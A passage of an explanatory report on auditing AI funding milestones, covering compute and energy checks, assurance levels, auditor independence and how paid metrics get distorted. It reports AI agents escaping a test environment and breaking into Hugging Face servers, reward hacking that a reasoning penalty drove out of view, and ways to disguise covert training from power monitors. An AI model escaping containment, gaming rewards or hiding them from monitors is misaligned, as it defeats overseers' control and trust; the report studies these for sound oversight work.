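| | Sealed test set | How well the system does on tasks it has not seen | The questions may have leaked |
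| Defence capability | Witnessed trials | What the system did on those days | The conditions may have been easier than the mission |
| | Fingerprint of the software | The base received the version that passed | The base may use different settings |
| | Alarm records from a working base | How often the guards heard a false alarm | Somebody may have switched the system off on bad days |

Evidence from a company with no stake in the result is more reliable than the developer's own records. For example, a cloud company's invoice is good evidence of chip-hours, unless the cloud company owns part of the developer.

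*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) judges that the leading AI companies probably keep meticulous records of their computing, because they need to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. It expects the main difficulty to be sorting the computing by use. An auditor should therefore expect more disputes about what the computing was used for than about how much was used. One way to settle them is to trace the final model back through its saved copies and list every job that produced one. The company would then need to explain any large job not on the list.

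### Checking a training run against its electricity use

Suppose a developer claims a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. The H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the run should have taken:

chip-hours = 10²⁶ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server, network and cooling, the electricity comes to:

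energy = 70 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The data centre's meter shows 60 GWh. On these assumptions, that is enough for only 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so either the claim or an assumption is wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Predicted energy |
|---|---|
| As above | 98 GWh |
| 1.0 kW per chip | 70 GWh |
| 44% utilisation, the highest figure for DeepSeek-V3 | 89 GWh |
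| 33% utilisation, the lowest for V3 against the 16-bit peak | 119 GWh |
| 8-bit numbers, at 40% of the 8-bit peak | 49 GWh |

The number format matters most because it is the only single change in the table that brings the prediction down to the meter reading. Utilisation would have to be 66 per cent to have the same effect, or each chip would have to draw only about 0.85 kW in total, when the H100 alone can draw 0.7 kW. Utilisation is very uncertain across the industry, but most of the plausible range is below 40 per cent, where the run would need more electricity and the gap between the prediction and the meter reading would widen.

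The developer can't explain a figure of 60 GWh just by saying that it used 8-bit numbers. It would have had to reach 33 per cent of the 8-bit peak speed, and V3 reached about 17 per cent. The energy saved may also be smaller than the gain in peak speed suggests. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Changing the number format altered it by a factor of up to 13.5, far more than changing the numbers' values or where the chip stored them. But most of that range came from 32-bit arithmetic, and going from 16 to 8 bits saved only about 30 per cent. A saving of that size would put the run at 69 GWh.

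Smaller errors can also add up. With 1.0 kW per chip and 44 per cent utilisation, the prediction is 64 GWh. That is close enough to the meter reading that an auditor should hesitate to call the claim false. The auditor can get a better estimate by metering a short rerun on the same machines and multiplying the energy per training step by the number of steps. This measurement replaces the guesses about format, utilisation and power.

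The check is more useful for exposing a false claim than for confirming a true one. A reading of 98 GWh would be consistent with the claimed run, but also with using the same chips to answer customers' questions for three months. Before concluding anything from a low reading, the auditor should make sure that no part of the run took place in another building.

### The European Commission's rules for estimating compute

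In its July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act, the European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible.

Developers can leave out the computing used for evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and operations they repeat to save memory. They can also leave out the training of a parent model that a new model learns to imitate. The specialists that DeepSeek trained for V4 seem to fall under this exclusion. A funder could reasonably count them anyway, since training them cost money.

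The developer may calculate FLOP from the hardware or from the model, but must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The error allowance is 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a report of 10²⁶ FLOP covers true values from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶. Under the electricity check's original assumptions, even 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need 69 GWh, so a reading of 60 GWh would contradict the claim despite the allowance.

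The allowance exists partly because developers may have to estimate before training ends, so an auditor who checks after the run can expect a smaller error. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its number format. That is simple enough for a legal threshold, but an auditor also needs to know the format to compare the FLOP count with electricity meter readings.

The Commission can request information and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A funder has no such powers, so it has to get access through the contract.

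### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal documents, staff statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
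| 2: moderate | Months | Deeper access to the model, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Everything inside the models, full accounts of computing, authority to examine any concern | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

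Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors had already piloted level 1. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI systems and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

The levels are meant for safety and security, but they are also relevant to anyone paying for a cost or energy milestone. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, which is a poor basis for releasing a tranche of funding. At level 2, the auditor sees the records of computing use, but a full audit would cost much of a £2 million contract like Doubleword's. A funder can save money by asking for level 2 evidence about only a single training run or energy test, rather than the whole company.

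### Research on verifying computation

Most research on verifying computation is meant for treaties. It examines whether an inspector could catch a government or company training a forbidden model, so it deals mainly with computing that the operator hides. A funder worries about nearly the opposite, that the developer will claim FLOP it never performed. This difference affects how much of the research a milestone auditor can use.

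In the A100 study, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the declared work had taken place and calculated how much extra work a trustworthy power meter could not rule out. In the worst case, this was more than the machine could have done in the declared number format running at full capacity for the whole period. Under the study's tightest restrictions, and with the inspector able to rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 per cent of the machine's capacity. This improvement supports metering a rerun, but a funder would still need to check that the declared work took place, which the study assumed.

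Other researchers try to identify the kind of work a chip is doing from its pattern of electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) trained a detector on the current that a chip draws when it is idle or running inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short periods in which the chip was training, including when the operator tried to disguise the training, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

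The detector's weak point was the reference recording. Leaving idle periods out of the recording made the detector raise alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. An auditor should therefore supervise the reference recording as closely as the final measurement.

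*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one power meter for a whole site can detect AI training, since a sensor on every chip would be hard to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in most five-minute stretches, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs over a day. All of these results come from simulated data, and any other machine whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm.

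Other proposals would collect evidence from the computers themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. An inspector could use them to check the declared work, but they would give no information about an undeclared second cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a guarantee processor, housed in a tamper-proof case, that would count FLOP. It also covers cryptographic proofs that a training run took place as described, and reports the objection that proofs revealing nothing else about the run require too much computing at this scale.

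For a tranche due next year, the usable methods are older, simpler ones that need no new chips: invoices, job logs, a calibrated meter and a partial rerun. An auditor using them may miss a determined fraud that also involves the cloud company, but the developer would have to falsify several records consistently and persuade other firms to help, all for a payment of a few million pounds.

### Satellites and power estimates

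Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity without the owner's permission. Large sites need huge chillers to keep their chips from overheating, and these are visible from space, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost. Its database covers 96 AI data centres with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of power for their computers. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 per cent to that figure.

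Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 15 days. The estimate shows that Google has the capacity for such a run there, but not that one took place. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the chips, but marks this as speculative.

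Satellite detection works less well for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A data centre for 1,000 H100s has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost ten months on 10,000 H100s, so the largest runs are likely to happen at sites that satellites can find. Many publicly funded projects are much smaller.

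An auditor who relies on an estimate made from satellite images should be able to repeat it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Satellite images are most useful for checking whether a claimed data centre exists and is large enough, before the auditor pays for a visit.

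### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

Shared methods and reference tests would make auditors' work easier. In January 2026 the British government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports that the centre will support research, testing and companies that develop AI assurance tools, and work with regulators and the AI Security Institute. The money comes from an £11 million fund for AI assurance, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*.

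The announcement describes a place to develop and validate tools, and doesn't mention auditing individual contracts. Its stated focus is risk and trust, not cost or energy. But a national measurement laboratory would be a sensible body to publish a standard procedure for metering energy per task, and the example programme's managers could ask it to review their own procedure.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses the sample

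Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor hoping for more work from the developer still has a reason to be lenient. They want the industry to move away from letting companies pay their own auditors, and call for progress by the end of 2026. Until that changes, audit firms should avoid relying heavily on any single client. Other professions often set the warning level at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, though that may be difficult to meet with so few leading AI companies.

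In a milestone programme, the funder can pay the auditor, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but may create another. A ministry that has publicly promised success may want a pass as much as the developer does, while a ministry that is short of money may prefer a failure. The fee should therefore be fixed in advance, and the auditor should give both parties the findings at the same time.

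The lead auditor should also own no shares in the developer. Banning the whole team from owning shares could exclude many of the people who understand the technology, so Brundage and colleagues would let other members hold shares if they disclose them.

The auditor has to choose the sample, because the 95 per cent calculation is invalid if the developer selects the 59 job records, even if those records are accurate. The auditor should draw the sample after the developer has handed over its fingerprints, so that nobody can alter the chosen records first. The auditor should also include every very large job, since one of them may account for most of the cost.

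Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. For the example programme, the public version could give the metric, the measurement boundary, the result, its error and the auditor's opinion without revealing any code. The developer should not be able to block publication because the programme failed.

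### When staff speak to auditors

Auditors can rarely learn from documents why somebody relabelled a failed run, so they need to talk to the staff who were there. These conversations can be risky when the company and its employees disagree about the rules, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according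 to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's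 near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and outsiders have not seen the policies or the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share.

Whichever account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions. A contract can reduce this risk by naming the staff the auditor may interview, stating what they may disclose, and giving them a secure channel for documents. It should also let any employee contact the auditor privately and protect those who do so in good faith. Employees could then check the rules before they spoke, and the developer could still act against someone who sent trade secrets to a competitor.

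### Proposals for evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies permanently, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would set up government evaluations of advanced models. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

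In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for evaluators inside the laboratories as part of a wider plan for legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The three dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

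An evaluator on the premises can see decisions as the company makes them, instead of relying on records chosen afterwards. But people who share an office for years can become reluctant to embarrass each other, so the evaluators would need to rotate and report to someone outside the company. These proposals concern the safety of the most advanced models. A funder checking a cost or energy milestone rarely needs anyone there all year, and could send an auditor for the baseline measurement, one unannounced visit and the final test.

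### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. A model's parameters can be worth billions and fit on a few disks, so each person with access adds to the risk of theft. Training logs can reveal methods that a competitor would like to copy, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law or export controls may also forbid the developer to show some material to some people.

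Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict terms. An AI auditor could work at the developer's offices on a monitored computer, and the audit firm could divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Confidentiality agreements would make auditors liable for leaks. Software can also let an outsider test a model without seeing it or revealing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, but only on small models not in commercial use.

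An auditor can usually check a cost or energy milestone without seeing the developer's most valuable secrets. Checking a FLOP count requires the number of active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours, all of which DeepSeek published for V3. A partial rerun requires the model's weights, but the developer can run it on its own machines while the auditor watches. Secrecy is a more serious problem for the drone detector, so the funder should choose testers with security clearance.

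A developer may still refuse to disclose information. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor assume the worst if the developer has no adequate reason for refusing, with a fair process for settling disagreements. Similarly, financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't obtain enough evidence. If the developer in the electricity check won't disclose its number format, for example, the auditor should not assume the 8-bit figure that would support the claim.

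## How paying for a metric distorts it

An auditor can confirm that a score is correct, but it may no longer measure what the funder thinks it measures. In the health ministry's milestone, the model has to translate 90 per cent of a fixed set of patient leaflets without a serious error. Suppose the developer knows which leaflets are in the set and spends its last six months on them. The auditor checks the marking and confirms a score of 92 per cent, but the same model scores 75 per cent on leaflets from outside the set. The set stopped being a fair sample once the developer had a reason to favour it.

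A Goodhart distortion occurs when rewarding people for a metric weakens its link to the goal it stands for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes Goodhart's 1975 remark that such links tend to collapse under pressure. More often they weaken by an unknown amount, and the right response depends on the cause.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four causes of this distortion, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise their scheme.

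Regressional Goodhart arises because a metric never matches its goal perfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose six firms each test a drone detector on 20 flights. The firm with the best score probably has a good detector, but it was probably also lucky. This looks like the easiest form of Goodhart to correct, because a funder that knows how noisy the test is can discount the score.

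In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not outside it. A developer may first cut energy per inference by handling requests in larger batches and keeping machines busy, which users barely notice. After that, it may have to shrink the model or shorten its answers, which lowers quality along with energy. This change can be abrupt, so the funder has little warning of it from the early savings.

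Causal Goodhart occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated but changing the metric does not affect the goal. Laboratories with a low training cost per FLOP may tend to have excellent engineers, who also build good models. Paying a weaker laboratory to lower its cost per FLOP won't give it such engineers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

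In adversarial Goodhart, somebody works out how the funder calculates the metric and exploits that knowledge. For example, a developer that learns the testers launch their drones from a particular hillside could train its detector to watch that hillside. Past experience is a poor guide here because an able opponent looks for weaknesses the funder has missed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its measurements may stop holding once AI systems can manipulate the scorer.

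More flights would make a detector's score depend less on luck, but they would not help against the developer that watches the hillside if the testers keep launching from there.

### The winner's luck

The regressional effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose ten firms bid to join the invented example programme, and its managers rank them by a score:

score = true quality + noise

Across the bidders, quality and noise each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither depends on the other. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

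winner's expected score = 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2

Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead. About 1.1 of the winner's expected score is true quality, and about 1.1 is luck. If the managers test the winner again, its score will fall by half on average. They might suspect the firm of cheating or slacking, although nothing about it has changed.

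The table shows how the result depends on the competition.

| Competition | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bidders, one test each | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Ten bidders, average of four tests | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Ten bidders, no noise at all | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 bidders, one test each | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Ten bidders, weaker firms inflate their scores more | 1.54 | 0.77 |

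Inviting more bidders produces a better winner, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more. The last row assumes a correlation of −0.5 between quality and noise, because a weak firm has more reason to inflate its results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a theory that does not require quality and noise to be independent.

Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the same model, in which a metric is the goal plus an error, with other distributions. With normal errors, they found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in quality, higher scores among the top scorers tend to go with worse results.

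Suppose one of the ten bidders has connected its power meter to only a tenth of its machines. It will report a tenth of its true energy per task, a bigger lead than good engineering is likely to give any of its rivals. The managers would choose that firm almost regardless of its quality, so they should check the best result more carefully than the others.

### Choosing which result to report

Even a single firm can inflate its score by luck if it tests several versions of its system and reports only the best result. With ten equally good versions, the reported score will on average exceed the true one by 1.54 standard deviations of the measurement noise. Critics have accused Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, of allowing something close to this.

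A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for the strength of each opponent:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 per cent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that a few large companies could test many versions in private, and that the site did not require every score to be made public. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

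Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The experiment shows how much a company could gain on similar questions by training on the data, but not that any company did so or that the model got better at anything else.

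Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking. They disclose this and say the study began when one of their own models seemed to appear in too few contests.

#### The operator's reply

LMArena, now known as Arena, accepted some of the criticism and disputed the rest. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias from picking the best version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions before release.

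The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the ranking, says the researchers simulated a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions. The note reports a different simulation of 50 identical versions, whose scores barely differed. It objects that the researchers drew scores from a normal distribution instead of using the site's scoring method, so the gain depended entirely on how wide they made the distribution.

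The arithmetic used for the ten bidders helps reconcile the two results. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 8 points. The best of 20 identical versions would then score about 15 points too high. A 100-point gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 54 points. That is far more than voting noise can produce, so voters would have to prefer some versions to others.

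Both sides could therefore be right about their own case. New votes would remove the 15 points gained by luck, but a version that voters really prefer would keep its lead. That lead might come from better answers or from a style that appeals to this site's visitors, and more votes from the same visitors can't show which.

The operator also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address companies' freedom to choose the highest-scoring version and leave the other scores unpublished. For a funder too, a passing result means much less after 26 unreported attempts than on the first try.

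#### The Green500

The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, used to let entrants choose when during a run to measure power. Efficiency is a machine's speed on a standard calculation divided by the power it draws. Because metering every part of a large machine is expensive, the least demanding rules required power readings from only one sixty-fourth of the computing nodes. The readings had to cover about a fifth of the run, and entrants could choose any fifth that avoided the first and last tenths. They could also leave out the power drawn by the network connecting the nodes.

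Those rules suited older machines, which draw nearly constant power. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements*, by Scogland, Azose and colleagues, gives the example of Colosse, which averaged 398.7 kilowatts (kW) over a seven-hour run. Its average in both the first and the last fifth was within 0.2 per cent of that. On machines with graphics chips, power tends to drop towards the end as the remaining calculation shrinks. Piz Daint in Switzerland averaged 833 kW over its run but only 698 kW in the last fifth.

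The operators of TSUBAME-KFC lowered the machine's power reading by 10.9 per cent in November 2013 by choosing the most favourable measurement interval, which raised its reported efficiency by about 12 per cent. A year later, L-CSC ranked first, and its operators could have reported 23.9 per cent higher efficiency by the same method. L-CSC led the third-placed machine by less than 20 per cent, so the choice of interval could have changed the ranking. An auditor would have found such a reading accurate and within the rules.

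Entrants could also improve their results by choosing which equipment to meter. *Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* (Scogland, 2014) points out that software can identify the chips that need the least voltage, so an entrant could meter only the nodes that contain them. It also reports that the measured efficiency of the German machine SuperMUC was 16 per cent lower under the strictest rules, which count the network, storage, cooling and power distribution, than under the loosest.

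The Green500 organisers tightened the rules in November 2015. Entrants now had to measure power over the whole run, include the network and meter more of the machine, according to SC15's *The Green500 List and its Continuing Evolution* (2015). The organisers had kept the old rules loose to encourage people to measure at all, so stricter rules could discourage them. Of the 267 power figures submitted for the November 2014 list, 233 were estimates rather than measurements.

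### Tests that leak into training

SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, lost much of its value even though nobody needed to cheat. It consists of 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source programs. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and passes if its own repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the collection in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping the sound ones.

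In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description left out. One test requires a function with a particular name, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features, as in one problem where the description mentions a single fault but the tests cover three.

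The models had also been trained on some of the answers. The programs are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from a later release of the program.

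The faulty tests made this leak more damaging. The audit found them in about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 per cent, even if every repair it wrote was correct. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent. A funder that set a pass mark of 90 per cent would largely have been paying for memorised answers.

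OpenAI now recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. That test is also partly public, so leaks may make it unreliable too.

### Penalising the visible sign

A penalty can distort a metric, just as a reward can. In October 2026, Google described a case from AI training that involved reward hacking, in which a model gets a high mark through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, it might make a program pass its tests without fixing the program's faults. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions the shortcut.

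Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have reported a great improvement. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

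In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the fall, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison. The features Google used to detect hacking are also only a proxy for it.

The result fits the causal form of Goodhart's law. Mentions had been a useful sign because hacking tended to produce them, and the penalty suppressed the mentions without stopping the hacking. A funder could make the same mistake by deducting money from a developer for every failed training run in its logs. The developer would probably then log fewer failures, whether or not fewer runs failed.

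### Work that nobody measures

Paying for one task can also draw effort away from another. Employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that they do so because most jobs contain several tasks, some much harder to measure than others.

In a simple version of their model, the worker is willing to do a moderate amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided among the tasks, so the worker can follow the employer's wishes. If the employer then adds a small bonus for the one task it can measure, the worker moves all of the effort to that task, because an hour there pays more and is no more tiring than an hour on any other.

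Real teams are rarely so single-minded, but even a partial shift of effort can do harm. Suppose the example programme's developer must cut energy per inference and make the system handle unusual requests reliably, but the funder measures only energy use. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Payment | Effort on energy | Effort on reliability | Total effort | Value if each task depends on the other (product) | Value if the tasks are separate (sum) |
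|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Bonus for lower energy | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

The bonus makes the team work harder and double its effort on energy. An auditor would confirm a large energy saving. But if an efficient system is useful only when it is also reliable, the value to the funder falls from 25 to 20. If efficiency and reliability are each useful on their own, the bonus is worthwhile.

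Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore argue that the harder it is to measure one important task, the smaller the bonus should be for other tasks that compete for the same people's time. In some cases the best bonus is zero, even for a task that the employer can measure perfectly. Splitting the work between teams can also help. One team could do the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another could do the rest for a fixed fee, so that neither has a reason to shift effort from one kind of task to the other.

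The case for a fixed fee depends on how much the developer would do without a bonus. Researchers who care about the result may work hard for a fixed fee, but a company may assign its best engineers to other customers, leaving little unmeasured effort for a bonus to displace. Clancy and colleagues' worry that firms coast when funders can't observe their effort is therefore a reason to pay a bonus. A funder has to judge whether a particular firm is more likely to coast without a bonus or to neglect unmeasured work with one.

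### Signs of distortion

Some patterns in the results should make a funder look more closely, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just past the pass mark | Developers stop spending once they have met the target | Examine every attempt, including the failures |
| Gains vanish on a fresh test | The new test is harder | Run an unchanged reference system on both tests |
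| Only the paid metric improves | Other measures take longer to respond | Choose related measures in advance, and look again after a set time |
| A definition changes just before the deadline | The old definition had a real fault | Calculate the result under both definitions |

Suppose several developers must each complete 900 out of 1,000 tasks, and all of them score between 900 and 910. If a developer sensibly stopped at the target, its record should show steady progress up to that point. A long run of near misses followed by one narrow pass suggests repeated attempts at the same level of ability. As with retakes of the drone test, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A system with a true success rate of 89 per cent would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching 900 at least once in five attempts.

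A fresh test needs a reference system that nobody has tuned to either set of questions. Suppose the developer's score falls from 92 to 84 per cent on 1,000 new tasks, while the reference system's falls from 80 to 79. Harder questions then account for about one point of the developer's eight-point drop. Chance typically moves such a score by only about one point, so it is unlikely to explain the other seven. The developer's system has probably adapted to the old tasks, though SWE-bench Verified shows that this can happen through ordinary training on public data.

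When only the paid metric improves, the funder should check other quantities that a real improvement would also change. If energy per task has halved and the number of tasks is the same, the data centre's electricity bill for the service should fall too. A bill that covers the previous quarter may not show the saving yet. If the next two bills don't show it either, billing delay is no longer a convincing explanation, and the auditor should look for machines or tasks that the metric leaves out.

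A change of definition can be a sign of good management. The Green500's organisers changed their rules to remove a distortion, and ARIA reconsidered its targets because AI training had changed. The change has done little harm if the developer passes under both the old and new definitions. If the developer passes only under the new one, the funder needs to know who proposed the change and whether that person had already seen the results, which dated drafts and emails can usually show.

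### When imperfect targets still help

A distorted target is less useful but may still be better than none. In the competition among ten bidders, choosing a firm at random gives an expected quality of 0, while choosing the firm with the highest score gives 1.1, about 70 per cent of what a perfect measure would achieve. Even when the weaker firms inflate their scores more, choosing the highest scorer gives 0.77.

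L-CSC's operators searched for the chip speed and voltage that would give the best result in the Green500 ranking. Scogland and colleagues report that adjusting these settings could improve the machine's efficiency by 22 per cent on the standard calculation. That improvement does not depend on which part of the run the operators chose to measure, so the ranking encouraged useful engineering even though it also left room for flattering measurements.

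Targets may also be most useful early on. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, but the company abandoned it about 18 months later. A funder that used the test for a short contract in 2024 would have had much less reason to regret it than one still paying for higher scores in 2026.

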